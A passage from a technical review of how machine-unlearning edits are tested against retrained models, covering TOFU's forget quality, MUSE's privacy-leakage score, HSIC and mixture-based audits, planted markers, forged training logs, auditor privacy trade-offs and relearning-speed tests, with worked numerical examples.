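| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

The same gap counts as a clear match in the first row and as a clear failure in the last.

A check by Maini and colleagues shows the effect on real models. They compared references with the plain pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had never seen any of the authors. The p-value was 0.165 on 40 questions and 0.030 on 200, which implies gaps of 0.25 and about 0.145. The test rejected on the 200 questions but not on the 40, even though the models were closer on the 200. On the largest forget set the p-value was 0.003. Maini and colleagues say that the test can't distinguish the pretrained model from the references on the forget sets, but two of their three p-values are below their own threshold.

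Whether those rejections are false alarms depends on the claim being tested. The pretrained model has no information about the forgotten authors, but it never learned the style of the other 180 or more, which a true match would have to show.

### Questions are not training runs

The p-value is calculated as if the questions were a random sample and the two models were fixed. Like Gao and colleagues' test on sampled responses, it therefore leaves out variation between seeds. With few questions, the test can also pass an edited model that lies well outside the range of reference models.

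Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio over raw probabilities partly because two reference models trained with different seeds might give the same answer different probabilities. But they didn't measure how much the truth ratio itself varies between seeds.

The test's formula also assumes that the ratios are independent. TOFU breaks this assumption because its 20 questions about each author draw on the same short biography, so a model that remembers one answer may well remember others. If ratios for the same author had a correlation of 0.1, an average over 400 questions would be about as precise as one over 138 independent questions, and an average over 40 about as precise as one over 14. Treating the ratios as independent therefore makes p-values too low.

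The second dependence instead makes p-values too high. Both models answer the same questions, and a question that is easy to guess is easy for both, so their two distributions resemble each other more than independent samples would. When Maini and colleagues compared references fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, the three p-values on forgotten questions were 0.77, 0.87 and 0.99. Three comparisons are too few to be conclusive, but a well-calibrated test would give values that high less often. Because the two dependences bias p-values in opposite directions, nobody knows how often the test rejects a true match at the 0.05 threshold.

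A permutation test could handle both problems by treating the author as the unit. The tester would swap the two models' labels for all 20 of an author's questions at once, recompute D, and repeat this for every combination of authors. Ten authors give 1,024 combinations and a smallest possible p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.002. TOFU's smallest forget set has only two authors, which give four combinations and a smallest p-value of 0.5, so the test couldn't show a difference there. Even a corrected test would compare only two particular models.

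### Passing with gibberish

Two models can have the same truth ratios even if they assign very different probabilities to the answers. Suppose a reference model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.20 per token and the wrong ones 0.19, while a badly damaged model assigns them 0.0020 and 0.0019. Both ratios are 0.95. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that models writing gibberish can pass for this reason, and rely on a separate measure of usefulness, *model utility*, to catch them. It combines nine results from the retain set, questions about real authors, and questions about general facts.

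The safeguard can miss damage to the model's answers about forgotten authors, because none of the nine results involves the forget set. Turani and colleagues found edits that ruin these answers and leave everything else intact. They measured fluency with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is clean rather than gibberish, and averaged this probability over the model's answers to questions in the forget set.

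The paper's own method, GUARD-IT, does not change the model's weights. It sorts the forget set into clusters by topic and computes, for each cluster, a direction in the model's internal activity. When a question resembles one of the clusters, GUARD-IT turns the model's activity away from that direction before the model produces its answer. The unmodified model handles all other questions. The table compares GUARD-IT with two other edits, PDU and GRUN-NPO, on Llama 3.2 models and the 40-question forget set.

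| Edit | Model size | Forget quality | Model utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-IT | 1B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| GRUN-NPO | 1B | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GUARD-IT | 3B | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| PDU | 3B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| GRUN-NPO | 3B | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The references score 0.92 for fluency, and 0.60 and 0.67 for utility. GRUN-NPO therefore passes the statistical test and matches the references on utility at both sizes. However, the larger model writes almost nothing but gibberish about the forgotten authors, which shows up only in the fluency score.

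The p-values also make small differences look large. A p-value of 0.77 corresponds to a gap of 6 questions in 40, and 0.58 to a gap of 7. At the 1B size, the fluent edit and the collapsed one differ by one question.

GUARD-IT no longer passes on the larger forget set, where its forget quality is 0.0014 for the 1B model and 0.0043 for the 3B model. The gap rises from 0.15 on the small set to 0.19 for the 1B model, and from 0.125 to 0.175 for the 3B model. The edit therefore matches somewhat less well when there is more to forget, but most of the drop in the p-value comes from having five times as many questions, since even a gap of 0.15 would have failed on 200 questions.

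Other results in the paper also count against a match. With GUARD-IT, four of five membership inference attacks had an AUC of about 0.25 when separating forgotten questions from similar unseen ones, and an attacker who reverses the guesses gets about 0.75. Forgotten questions stand out because their loss is too high. Turani and colleagues also say that anyone who has the weights can recover the original model, since GUARD-IT doesn't change them. At best, the results support the claim that outputs on the forget set match.

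Some broken models do fail the test. In Maini and colleagues' checks, a network with random weights failed against all three references, with p-values of 0.0005 and below. But the test can miss a failure even when the edited model doesn't produce gibberish, because it ignores which question each ratio belongs to. Suppose the forget set covers two authors. The reference happens to guess well about the first and badly about the second, while the edited model guesses badly about the first and still remembers the second. The two sets of 40 ratios could be identical, giving a p-value of 1. Comparing the models question by question would reveal the difference.

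### Replacing the p-value with a distance

Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, extended TOFU with 3,770 generated pictures of its fictitious authors. Before adopting forget quality, they tested it on models whose training data overlapped by known amounts. They split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, the first on one part, the second on two, and so on. They then compared each model's truth ratios with those of the model trained on all the data. A good measure should show the models getting steadily closer to that model as they share more of its data.

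The p-value did not rise and fall as expected. It was the same for the models trained on 10% and 20% of the data, and the values for 60% and 80% were out of order. With one model per step, the random seed could cause such a reversal. But the Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances did rise and fall as expected on the same ten models, so at least part of the problem comes from the p-value itself. One likely reason is that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic uses only the point where the gap between the two cumulative distributions is largest.

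Dontsov and colleagues switched to 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each distribution is from an even mixture of the two. This score doesn't shrink just because the forget set has more questions, but nobody knows what a good value is. In their main experiment, the model already scored 0.85 out of 1 before any edit. None of the 11 edits scored higher, and one scored 0.18. A second model scored 0.97 before editing.

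Like KLoM, the score needs a baseline from references compared with one another, and CLEAR has only one reference.

### MUSE and the privacy-leakage score

*MUSE* (2024) uses news articles and books instead of invented authors, and judges edits on six criteria. For privacy, it runs a membership inference attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least likely tokens in a text. A text that the model has trained on tends to contain fewer very surprising tokens. The benchmark runs the attack on the edited model and on a retrained one, and reports

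PrivLeak = 100 · (AUC_edited − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained.

The AUC is the probability that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random text never used in training. A large negative PrivLeak means the edit removed too little, and a large positive one means it made the loss on the forget set abnormally high. If the AUC is 0.48 for the retrained model and 0.60 for the edited one, PrivLeak is +25.

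The retrained model's AUC is a better target than 0.5, and the two can differ. Turani and colleagues report a PrivLeak of 109.5 for one edit on the news articles. No AUC can exceed 1, so the retrained model's must have been 0.48 or lower.

But the retrained model is a single run, and its AUC contains noise. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob is sensitive to the choice of texts and can vary widely between random samples. The training seed adds more variation. In the MoME experiments on pedestrian photographs, retrained models' attack scores had a standard deviation of 0.032. At an AUC of about 0.48, that would equal nearly 7 points of PrivLeak. Language models may vary less, but this can't be measured from the benchmark's single retrained model.

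*GROM* (2026) reports −3.80 on the news articles, where two older edits score above 100, and GUARD-IT reaches −1.0. Both are far better than the older edits, but with only one retrained model as the reference, we can't tell whether −1.0 is better than −3.80. A second retrained model might score −5 against the first.

Like forget quality, PrivLeak doesn't measure whether the model can still write. Turani and colleagues point out that MUSE has no measure of fluency. On the books data, five gradient-based edits scored zero for memorised text, the best possible score, but their utility scores ranged from 0 to 52.7, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model.

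### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested which of the many measures in use work. They fine-tuned 30 models on data containing the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, in formats from question-and-answer pairs to biographies, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. A measure is *faithful* if it separates the two groups, which they score by AUC. It is *robust* if its result for an edited model still holds after they round the model's weights to four bits or briefly train it on the forget set again. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, which is low if either one is low.

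| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% Prob attack | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength ranked first of the 12 measures tested. It measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest, so a model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. The truth ratio was the most faithful measure, which supports Maini and colleagues' choice of measure, though not their choice of test.

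These results show which measures detect knowledge, but not which ones detect a match with a retrained model. Forget quality, the one measure in TOFU designed for that purpose, was not among the 12. An edit that suppresses too much knowledge would also get an ideal score on a measure of only how much knowledge is left. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison of edits, the reference scored 0.31 for forgetting and an edit called GradDiff scored 0.97, because it had suppressed the answers far below the level of a model that never saw them. GradDiff scored only 0.003 on a separate privacy measure based on closeness to the reference.

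Low robustness is also not always a fault in a measure. If rounding the weights brings forgotten answers back, the model's outputs have changed, and the measure's score should change too. Dorna and colleagues count this against the measure because the knowledge must have been present all along. That reasoning is sound for claims about what the weights contain, but less so for claims about the released model's outputs.

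Papers also define the truth ratio differently, so readers comparing them should check which version each one uses. Dorna and colleagues changed the formula to the probability of the right answer divided by the sum of the probabilities of the right and a wrong answer, so a high value now means more knowledge. They also describe a third version, the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, and attribute it to *TOFU*, although the formula printed in *TOFU* does not take this minimum. Under this third version, a model that assigns the right answer twice the probability of the wrong one scores the same as a model that assigns it half the probability.

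### What papers report in late 2026

Single-reference scores are still common. In an October 2026 version of their paper, Turani and colleagues report forget quality with the 0.05 threshold, along with PrivLeak, memorisation, utility and fluency. *GROM*, from August, also uses PrivLeak. Adding a fluency score improves on the original TOFU protocol because it detects collapsed models that the utility score misses.

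Two papers also use the tests for faithfulness and robustness. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends them to 20 measures and 150 edited models. Its top-ranked measure is its own new score, which is based on the model's internal activity. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same tests to models that handle both images and text. Both papers make it easier to find leftover knowledge, but a measure can pass both tests without being able to detect a match.

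### What several references would change

Training more reference models with different seeds would show how much references normally differ from one another. Suppose the gap between an edited model's truth ratios and a reference's is 0.15. The edited model is unremarkable if the gaps between references are typically 0.10 to 0.17, but it is an outlier if they are 0.03 to 0.05, even though the p-value on 40 questions is 0.77 in both cases.

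Maini and colleagues' checks give a rough answer. Their references trained on 90% and 99% of the data differed by 0.15 on 40 forgotten questions, and those trained on 90% and 95% differed by 0.06 on 200. For the 1B model, GUARD-IT's gap from its reference was 0.15 on the smaller forget set, the same as the gap between two references, and 0.19 on the larger one, about three times the gap between references. The comparison is loose because it mixes different base models and uses one pair of references for each set, but it is better evidence about whether the models match than the p-values are.

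Using several reference models would also correct the error bars. Turani and colleagues ran each edit with five seeds and found that most scores barely changed. But they compared all five runs with the same reference, so an unusual reference would shift every result in the same direction without widening the error bars. They also used a single original model, so the error bars leave out that source of variation too.

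Training several references takes little compute for small models. Dorna and colleagues report that an experiment with the 1B model takes 15 minutes on a GPU with 20 gigabytes of memory. If fine-tuning a reference takes that long, the 19 references needed for a one-sided rank test would take less than five hours. Benchmark designers could train them once and publish them, as they already do with the single reference. For models that take weeks to train, even a second reference may be impractical.

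## Tests that need no retrained model

Developers edit models to avoid retraining, so a test that requires retraining removes that benefit. An outside auditor may also lack the data and training recipe needed to retrain. The SWAP test and the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues need no retrained models, but the tester must still train original models on chosen data, so the results describe an editing procedure. Other tests examine the released model itself.

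A test that doesn't use a retrained model may test a different claim. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects that a retrained model is an unverifiable counterfactual, and proposes instead that a model's outputs should not depend on whether the examples come only from the retain set or from a mixture that includes the forget set. Even a retrained model could fail this criterion. For example, if the forget set for an age-guessing model holds mostly older people, a retrained model would guess higher ages on the mixture. Meeting the criterion is not evidence that an edited model matches a retrained one.

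### Dependence within a subset

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, look for traces that a whole group of examples leaves in a model. Their test needs the edited model and three sets of images of equal size, say 1,000 each: one from the forget set, one from the retain set and one that the model never trained on. It has four steps:

1. Run the forget-set images through the model and record the activity in its last or next-to-last layer.
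2. Split the images into two random halves and compute a measure of dependence between them. Shuffle the second half and compute it again, 200 times in all.
3. Do the same for the other two sets.
4. Compare the three sets of 200 values by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the forget set's values are closer to those of the never-seen images, count the subset as forgotten.

The measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n pairs of observations,

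HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

K holds the similarity between each pair of observations in the first list, and L does the same for the second. H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal. If the lists were people's heights and weights, HSIC would be high when people of similar height also had similar weights. With enough data and a suitable kernel, HSIC approaches zero only if the two quantities are independent.

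Zhang and colleagues expect dependence because training fits all the examples with the same weights, so each example influences the model's output on the others. They tested this by training a small network on batches that kept the same examples throughout. Examples from the same batch had a higher HSIC than examples from different batches. But they counted reshuffles of the same examples as separate observations, so the p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ exaggerates the evidence.

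There is a problem with this explanation. Heights and weights come in natural pairs, but the two halves of a set of images do not, and the test pairs them at random. In an ordinary HSIC test, random shuffles show what the values look like when there is *no* dependence. The average over all shuffles is exactly

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1),

where a and b are the average similarities between different images within each half, on the Gaussian kernel's scale from 0 to 1. With 500 images in each half, the average is 0.00050 if a and b are 0.5, and 0.00032 if they are 0.6. The test therefore measures how spread out the outputs are, not whether one half depends on the other.

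The paper's mathematical argument has a related gap. It shows that HSIC is zero for never-seen images because, once the weights are fixed, random draws from the two halves are independent. The same step would give zero for training images.

The test may still work because models usually separate the classes more sharply on images they trained on, which spreads the outputs out. If so, the test detects the same overconfidence that membership inference detects, pooled over many images.

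### Results on retrained models

Zhang and colleagues first checked the test on models they had retrained without the forget set, using five seeds for each setting. They measured how well it distinguished subsets of the retain set from subsets of the forget set. The table gives F1 scores for a forget set of 10% of the data. F1 combines the share of training subsets that the test identified with the share of subsets it labeled as training data that were labeled correctly.

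| Network and dataset | 400 images | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN, SVHN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On AllCNN, the simpler network, the test needs 2,000 images to beat the F1 score of 0.67 that a rule would get by calling every subset "training data". A request to delete one person's few photographs is therefore too small for this test. The test also needs a model that has trained long enough to fit its data closely. On CIFAR-100, the F1 score was 0.59 after a tenth of the training and 1.00 after four fifths, so an auditor may detect nothing in a model that barely overfits.

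The next table shows how often subsets of 1,000 forgotten CIFAR-10 images passed as never seen, using ResNet-18's next-to-last layer.

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Subsets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 94% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 83% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 54% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 4% |

Retrained models failed the test on 6% of subsets, and on 13% when it used the final layer. Random labelling passed almost as often as the retrained models, and Zhang and colleagues call it strong unlearning. But its accuracy on the forget set is about 12 standard deviations above the retrained models' average, so it does not match them. For Sparsity, the test had an F1 score of only 0.59 on subsets whose status was known, so its verdict on that method is weak evidence.

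HSIC also depends on the mix of classes in the images. If the forget set is a single class, the model's outputs for it will resemble one another and HSIC should be low, even in the original model. An auditor would therefore need reference images with the same mix of classes. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that general damage to a model may look like unlearning in this test.

### Estimating how much has been forgotten

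Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a percentage. Their method, statistical membership inference, treats the model's internal features on the forget set as a mixture:

forget set ≈ (1 − ρ) · training examples + ρ · never-seen examples.

At ρ = 0 the forget set still looks like training data, and at ρ = 1 it looks entirely new. The basic version finds the ρ that best reproduces the covariance of the forget set's features. The more accurate version, SMI-M, uses a kernel to turn each group of features into a single point. If u, m and v are the points for the forget set, the training examples and the never-seen examples, the estimate is

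ρ = ⟨u − m, v − m⟩ / ‖v − m‖²,

with anything below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. SMI-M takes about 4 seconds, including 200 resamplings to estimate uncertainty, while training one shadow model takes 41 minutes. The estimates settle down at about 200 forgotten examples.

The formula projects u onto the line from m to v and ignores its distance from that line. If m is at (0, 0) and v at (10, 0), then (9, 0) and (9, 6) both score 90%, although the second is farther from both m and v. An edit that distorts the forget set's features in some new direction can therefore get a good score. Sun and colleagues themselves argue that forgotten examples occupy different positions from never-seen ones, which is a reason to doubt the mixture model. Their theorem does not prove this difference, because it only adds a term to an upper bound on an attack's error.

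Fully retrained models should score close to 100% on SMI-M when the forget set is random, but they scored between 90% and 94%. Fine-tuned models scored between 55% and 69%, and models edited with SCRUB scored between 62% and 78%. These gaps are large enough to distinguish the edited models from retrained ones, but an auditor with only one edited model would not know whether a score of 88% was a pass.

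The score also depends on the kernel. Cutting the bandwidth to a quarter of its usual value lowered SMI-M's score for models retrained without 5% of CIFAR-100 from 90% to 24%. Sun and colleagues could tell that 24% was wrong because they had retrained models. They also rank SMI-M above membership attacks because its scores for those models are closest to 100%, but a method that always returned 100% would rank first, so a useful test must also give the original model a low score.

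### Planted markers

An auditor can avoid retraining by arranging in advance for the retrained model's behaviour to be predictable. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, describe schemes in which users plant a trigger in their own data. For example, a user adds a small coloured square to some photographs and labels them all "ship". A model trained on them learns to label photographs with the square "ship". The user then requests deletion and tests the model on new photographs with the square. If nobody else used the same mark, a retrained model should respond to it only by chance.

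Suppose a model that kept the data answers "ship" 90% of the time, and one that never saw it 10% of the time. The user tries five photographs and concludes that the developer kept the data if at least three answers are "ship". If the answers are independent, each kind of error has a probability of about 0.9%, and few other tests are this powerful with so little computation.

The marker has to be in place before training, so it cannot help someone who discovers afterwards that a company used their data. It also provides evidence only about the marked examples, and a developer could detect and delete those without deleting anyone else's data. Sun and colleagues point out that a standard defence against planted triggers can also stop the model from responding to the marker without removing the data's other effects.

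*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) shows how narrow such evidence can be in language models. A model was trained on two secrets, one in ordinary duplicated text and one behind a trigger phrase, then edited until the content counted as forgotten on a standard check. The trigger still produced its secret every time. However, the documents used to train the trigger were in the retain set, so a retrained model would presumably have learned it too. The result shows that the secret can still be recovered, but not that the edited model differs from a retrained one.

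Attempts to extract unlearned text can also cause false alarms. A soft-token attack feeds a language model input vectors that need not correspond to real words, and adjusts them until the model produces the target text. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this attack extracted TOFU's answers even from base models never fine-tuned on the benchmark. The attack can supply the information itself, so its success is not evidence that the model has retained the text.

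### Can fine-tuning unlearn?

*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that doesn't need a retrained reference model, a large set of shadow models or changes to the original training. The framework draws on the "proof of ignorance", a demonstration that someone lacks certain knowledge. Across six datasets and ten methods, Ye, Zhu and colleagues found that retraining and fine-tuning can both unlearn effectively, a more favourable verdict on fine-tuning than most audits reach. Methods that deliberately undo the model's optimisation failed and damaged the model.

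Other audits found fine-tuning easy to distinguish from retraining. SMI-M scores it well below retraining, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a large lower bound on its ε. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the audits test different claims. The ε bound combines weak evidence from thousands of images, so a model can fail that audit even if it appears unaffected by any single image.

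Ye and colleagues report that retraining and fine-tuning can succeed "even when the target data remain in the original dataset". If this means that the model trained on the target data again, it could match a model retrained without the data only if the data had very little influence. Success on their test is therefore better evidence that a model no longer reveals the data than that it matches a retrained one.

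Both audits revealed problems with edits that use the curvature of the loss. Ye and colleagues found that these edits fail even when they have a formal certificate. Sarmasarkar and colleagues obtained their highest ε bound for such an edit, applied to a network that the edit's certificate did not cover.

### Forged training histories

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Governing AI Forgetting* that AI operators routinely fail to comply with deletion requirements. Some tests are meant to catch dishonest developers. Planted markers can show that a developer secretly kept the data, and Ye and colleagues report that their framework withstands fake attempts at unlearning. A developer might also leave the model unchanged and present false evidence of retraining.

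A training log would be the obvious evidence. In proof of learning, the developer saves the model's weights at regular points, along with the batches and settings used. A verifier starts from one saved point, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. The verifier allows small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

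Thudi and colleagues used that allowance to forge training records. Suppose a batch contains the forgotten example and one other, with gradients of 3 and 5, which average 4. Two retained examples with gradients of 2 and 6 would produce the same step, so the developer writes those into the log instead. An exact substitute is hard to find for a real network with millions of weights, so the developer samples many batches of retained examples and keeps the one that produces the closest step.

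Because a model's final weights cannot show whether it has unlearned data, Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can claim only to have run a particular algorithm designed so that outsiders can check it.

One response is to remove the allowance for error. If the developer and the verifier use the same hardware and software in deterministic mode, repeating an honest step gives exactly the same result, so any mismatch exposes an approximate forgery. The verifier can check a random sample of steps instead of repeating them all. In a run of 100 epochs with 400 batches each, one forgotten example appears in 100 of the 40,000 batches. Checking 1% of the steps would catch at least one forgery about 63% of the time, and checking 5% would catch one more than 99% of the time.

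Exact checking does not help if the retain set contains an identical copy of the forgotten example. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle of toy bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, the builder can return the other friend's spare brick and leave the castle unchanged.

The auditor can also prevent the developer from choosing batches by issuing a new random seed after the deletion request. The developer must then show a training run whose starting weights and data order follow from that seed, and such a run is extremely unlikely to end at the original model's weights. This makes a false claim of retraining much harder to support, but it requires the developer to retrain the model.

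### Proofs about the process

Cryptography can provide evidence about a computation without making the verifier repeat it. Tang and colleagues describe two approaches, one of which runs the edit inside trusted hardware that certifies which program ran. The other produces a short mathematical proof that the computation followed the agreed steps, and links successive records so that the developer cannot change an earlier one undetected.

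If such a proof covers retraining on a dataset that excludes the forget set, the model is a retrained model by definition and no statistical test is needed. If it covers gradient ascent, it shows that the developer ran gradient ascent but leaves open whether the result matches a retrained model. The proof also depends on an accurate list of the data it covers, since a developer could put a deleted photograph back under another name.

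The developer may also serve a different model from the one the auditor checked. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) describes a server that prepares a clean model for inspection while the old one keeps answering customers. Neither comparing model distributions nor looking for traces of the deleted data in the clean model would reveal this, so the evidence has to cover the model that customers use.

A guarantee about distributions may also be of little use to the person who asked for deletion. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that guarantees based on training randomness provide no inspectable evidence about a particular record.

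### What the auditor learns about everyone else

The developer may also have reason to distrust the auditor, because an auditor who can query the model well enough to check a deletion may also find out whose data remain in it. Tang and colleagues analyse this as two games.

In the first game, the developer computes the full edit, a change of Δ in the weights, and applies a fraction η of it, from η = 0 (no change) to η = 1 (the complete edit). The auditor questions the model and decides whether the edit was complete. Let α be the probability of passing an incomplete edit, and α′ the probability of failing a complete one. In the second game, the auditor uses the same answers to guess whether another person's example, z, is in the retain set. Let β be the auditor's advantage over random guessing.

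For models with a convex loss, Tang and colleagues prove that

β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′) − correction terms.

κ measures how exposed z is. It is large when training on z moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forget set, and when z's effect is large compared with the forget set's. A question sensitive to one of these effects is then sensitive to the other. In the simplest test problem, with forget sets of up to a tenth of the data, κ was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed examples and near zero for most retained examples. With κ at 0.2 and both error rates at 5%, the main term of the bound is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percentage points.

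The bound is weaker for large datasets. With a fixed number of questions and fixed noise in the answers, one person's effect on the model is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, so β shrinks as the training set grows. The correction terms shrink at about the same rate as the main term and can cancel it. The theorem shows how the two kinds of detection are linked but does not prove a sizeable leak for every model.

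Tang and colleagues found the same tension in experiments on neural networks. They trained 128 networks on shopping records and 32 on CIFAR-10, then compared complete edits with shortened ones. Asking more questions made the auditor better at both games, and ten random questions were enough to detect an edit that was only a tenth complete. The experiments did not compare edited networks with retrained ones, so passing the audit would show only that the developer had finished the edit.

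Adding noise to the answers does not remove the trade-off, because it makes both games harder and the auditor can compensate by asking more questions. Limiting the auditor to questions that reveal nothing about retained examples would work in principle, but designing such questions requires knowing which examples were retained. Cryptographic proofs leak less because the auditor verifies a proof instead of questioning the model, but if the proof discloses gradients or weights, the auditor could use them to reconstruct training data. Tang and colleagues consider it an open problem to design an audit that withstands a dishonest developer, forged evidence and a curious auditor at the same time.

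## Relearning speed as a test

Unlike the tests described so far, a relearning test trains the model a little further and measures how quickly the removed behaviour returns. A model that still stores something from the forget set should usually learn that material faster than a model that was never trained on it.

The idea comes from psychology. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the difference *savings*. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that savings can detect memories that tests of recall and recognition miss.

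### Same answers, different weights

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes a classifier as two parts in sequence. The first turns an image into an internal representation, and the second turns that representation into a prediction. An edit can change the second part and leave the first almost untouched. The edited model then gives the same answers as a retrained model would, but its internal representation of the forget set differs from the retrained model's.

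Suppose a model has two weights. Weight b detects a fact in the input, weight a turns the detection into an answer, and the output is a·b. In the original model both weights are 1, so the output is 1. An edit sets a to 0 and leaves b at 1. A retrained model never learned the fact, so a is 0 and b is still at its starting value of 0.1. The edited and retrained models both output 0.

A tester now trains both models to output 1, using gradient descent on half the squared error with a step size of 0.1. Each step adds 0.1 · (1 − ab) · b to a, and 0.1 · (1 − ab) · a to b. The edited model's output passes 0.5 after 6 steps and the retrained model's after 31, because the edited model still has a working detector.

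A different edit might set both weights to 0. This model also outputs 0, but it never relearns, because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight. It still does not match the retrained model.

A relearning curve depends only on a model's weights and the random choices made during further training, so a clear difference between two models' curves shows that their weights do not match. Their outputs could still be identical before that training, as they are for the first edited model and the retrained one.

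### Measuring savings

The tester takes copies of several edited models and several retrained ones, and trains them all on the removed material with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of examples per step. At regular intervals, the tester measures each model's accuracy on that material. If T is the average number of steps a group needs to reach a threshold chosen in advance,

savings = 1 − T_edited / T_retrained.

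Unlearning researchers have used the same ratio under the name Anamnesis Index. The 2024 survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* describes it as the edited model's relearning time divided by the retrained model's. Relearning time is how long a model takes to come within a small margin of the original model's accuracy. According to the survey, a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a much lower value is a sign that information remains.

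In a hypothetical test, five retrained models reach the threshold after 190, 190, 200, 205 and 215 steps, an average of 200. Five edited models, each made from a separate original model, take 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170 steps, an average of 160. Savings are 1 − 160/200, or 20%. Allowing for variation between seeds in both groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 26%, so the edited models relearn faster.

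A single edited model would give a much weaker result. The retrained models have a standard deviation of 10.6 steps, so the prediction interval for one new retrained model is 168 to 232 steps. An edited model that takes 180 steps has savings of 10%, but it falls within this interval, and the p-value is about 0.16.

Evidence for a match again requires an equivalence test. With five models of each kind and the same relative spread, the 90% interval extends about six points on either side of the observed savings. A tester who allows a 10% margin could therefore establish equivalence only if the observed savings were within about 3.5 points of zero.

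Some models may not reach the threshold within the tester's step limit, so their average relearning time is unknown. A rank test can still include them because it uses only the order in which models finish. If the limit is 2,000 steps, a model that hasn't reached the threshold by then ranks behind every model that has.

Savings can also be negative. If the edited models took 260 steps on average, savings would be −30%, which counts against a match as much as +30% does. Much of the literature instead treats slow relearning as success. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) designs an edit to delay relearning as long as possible. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer "No idea" and judge the edit partly by how little the model recovers. Resistance to relearning is a sensible goal for a developer who publishes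 a model's weights and wants dangerous knowledge to stay out of it, but a model that resists relearning more than a retrained one does fails to match it.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) argues that relearning time is an unsuitable measure because models regain their performance on forgotten data so easily. This is a good reason to distrust a relearning time reported on its own, but a weaker objection to comparing edited models with retrained ones, provided the tester measures often enough. If both recover within one epoch, the tester can't distinguish them by counting epochs but may be able to by counting steps.

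### Retrained models relearn too

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers that had been retrained without one class and never predicted it. On CIFAR-10, a relearning attack called PRA raised these models' accuracy on the missing class to 65.9% on average, but raised that of models edited with SCRUB to only 23.7%. SCRUB's models therefore regained the class less readily than the retrained ones did. Without the retrained models for comparison, a tester might take the 23.7% as proof that SCRUB had left the class in the weights.

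In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) ran a relearning test on models that generate images. Their editing method, also called UNO, trains on the retain set while pushing the gradients for the retain and forget sets towards right angles, so that learning one set does little to restore the other. They removed the digit 1 from models of handwritten digits (MNIST) and male faces from models of celebrity portraits (CelebA). They then trained each edited model, and a model trained only on the retain set, for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images.

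The table gives the increase in the share of each model's generated images that belong to the removed class, divided by the same increase for the retrained model. A value of 1 means the model matches the retrained one on this measure.

| Edit | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | not reported |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.32 | not reported |
| Latent-feature edit | 0.26 | 1.44 |
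| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO alternating with surgery | 0.29 | 1.53 |

Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the edits removed the digit but left the faces encoded in the weights. The conclusion about the faces (CelebA) is reasonable, but the edited MNIST models also fail to match the retrained one, and by a wider margin. Each model generated 128 images, and the ratios imply that the retrained MNIST model gained about 111 images of the digit while the edited models gained at most 35, so something in the edited models was still suppressing the digit.

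The gradient-ascent model scored best for resistance because it had collapsed. Its error on a standard measure of image quality was 612, compared with 20.7 for the original model.

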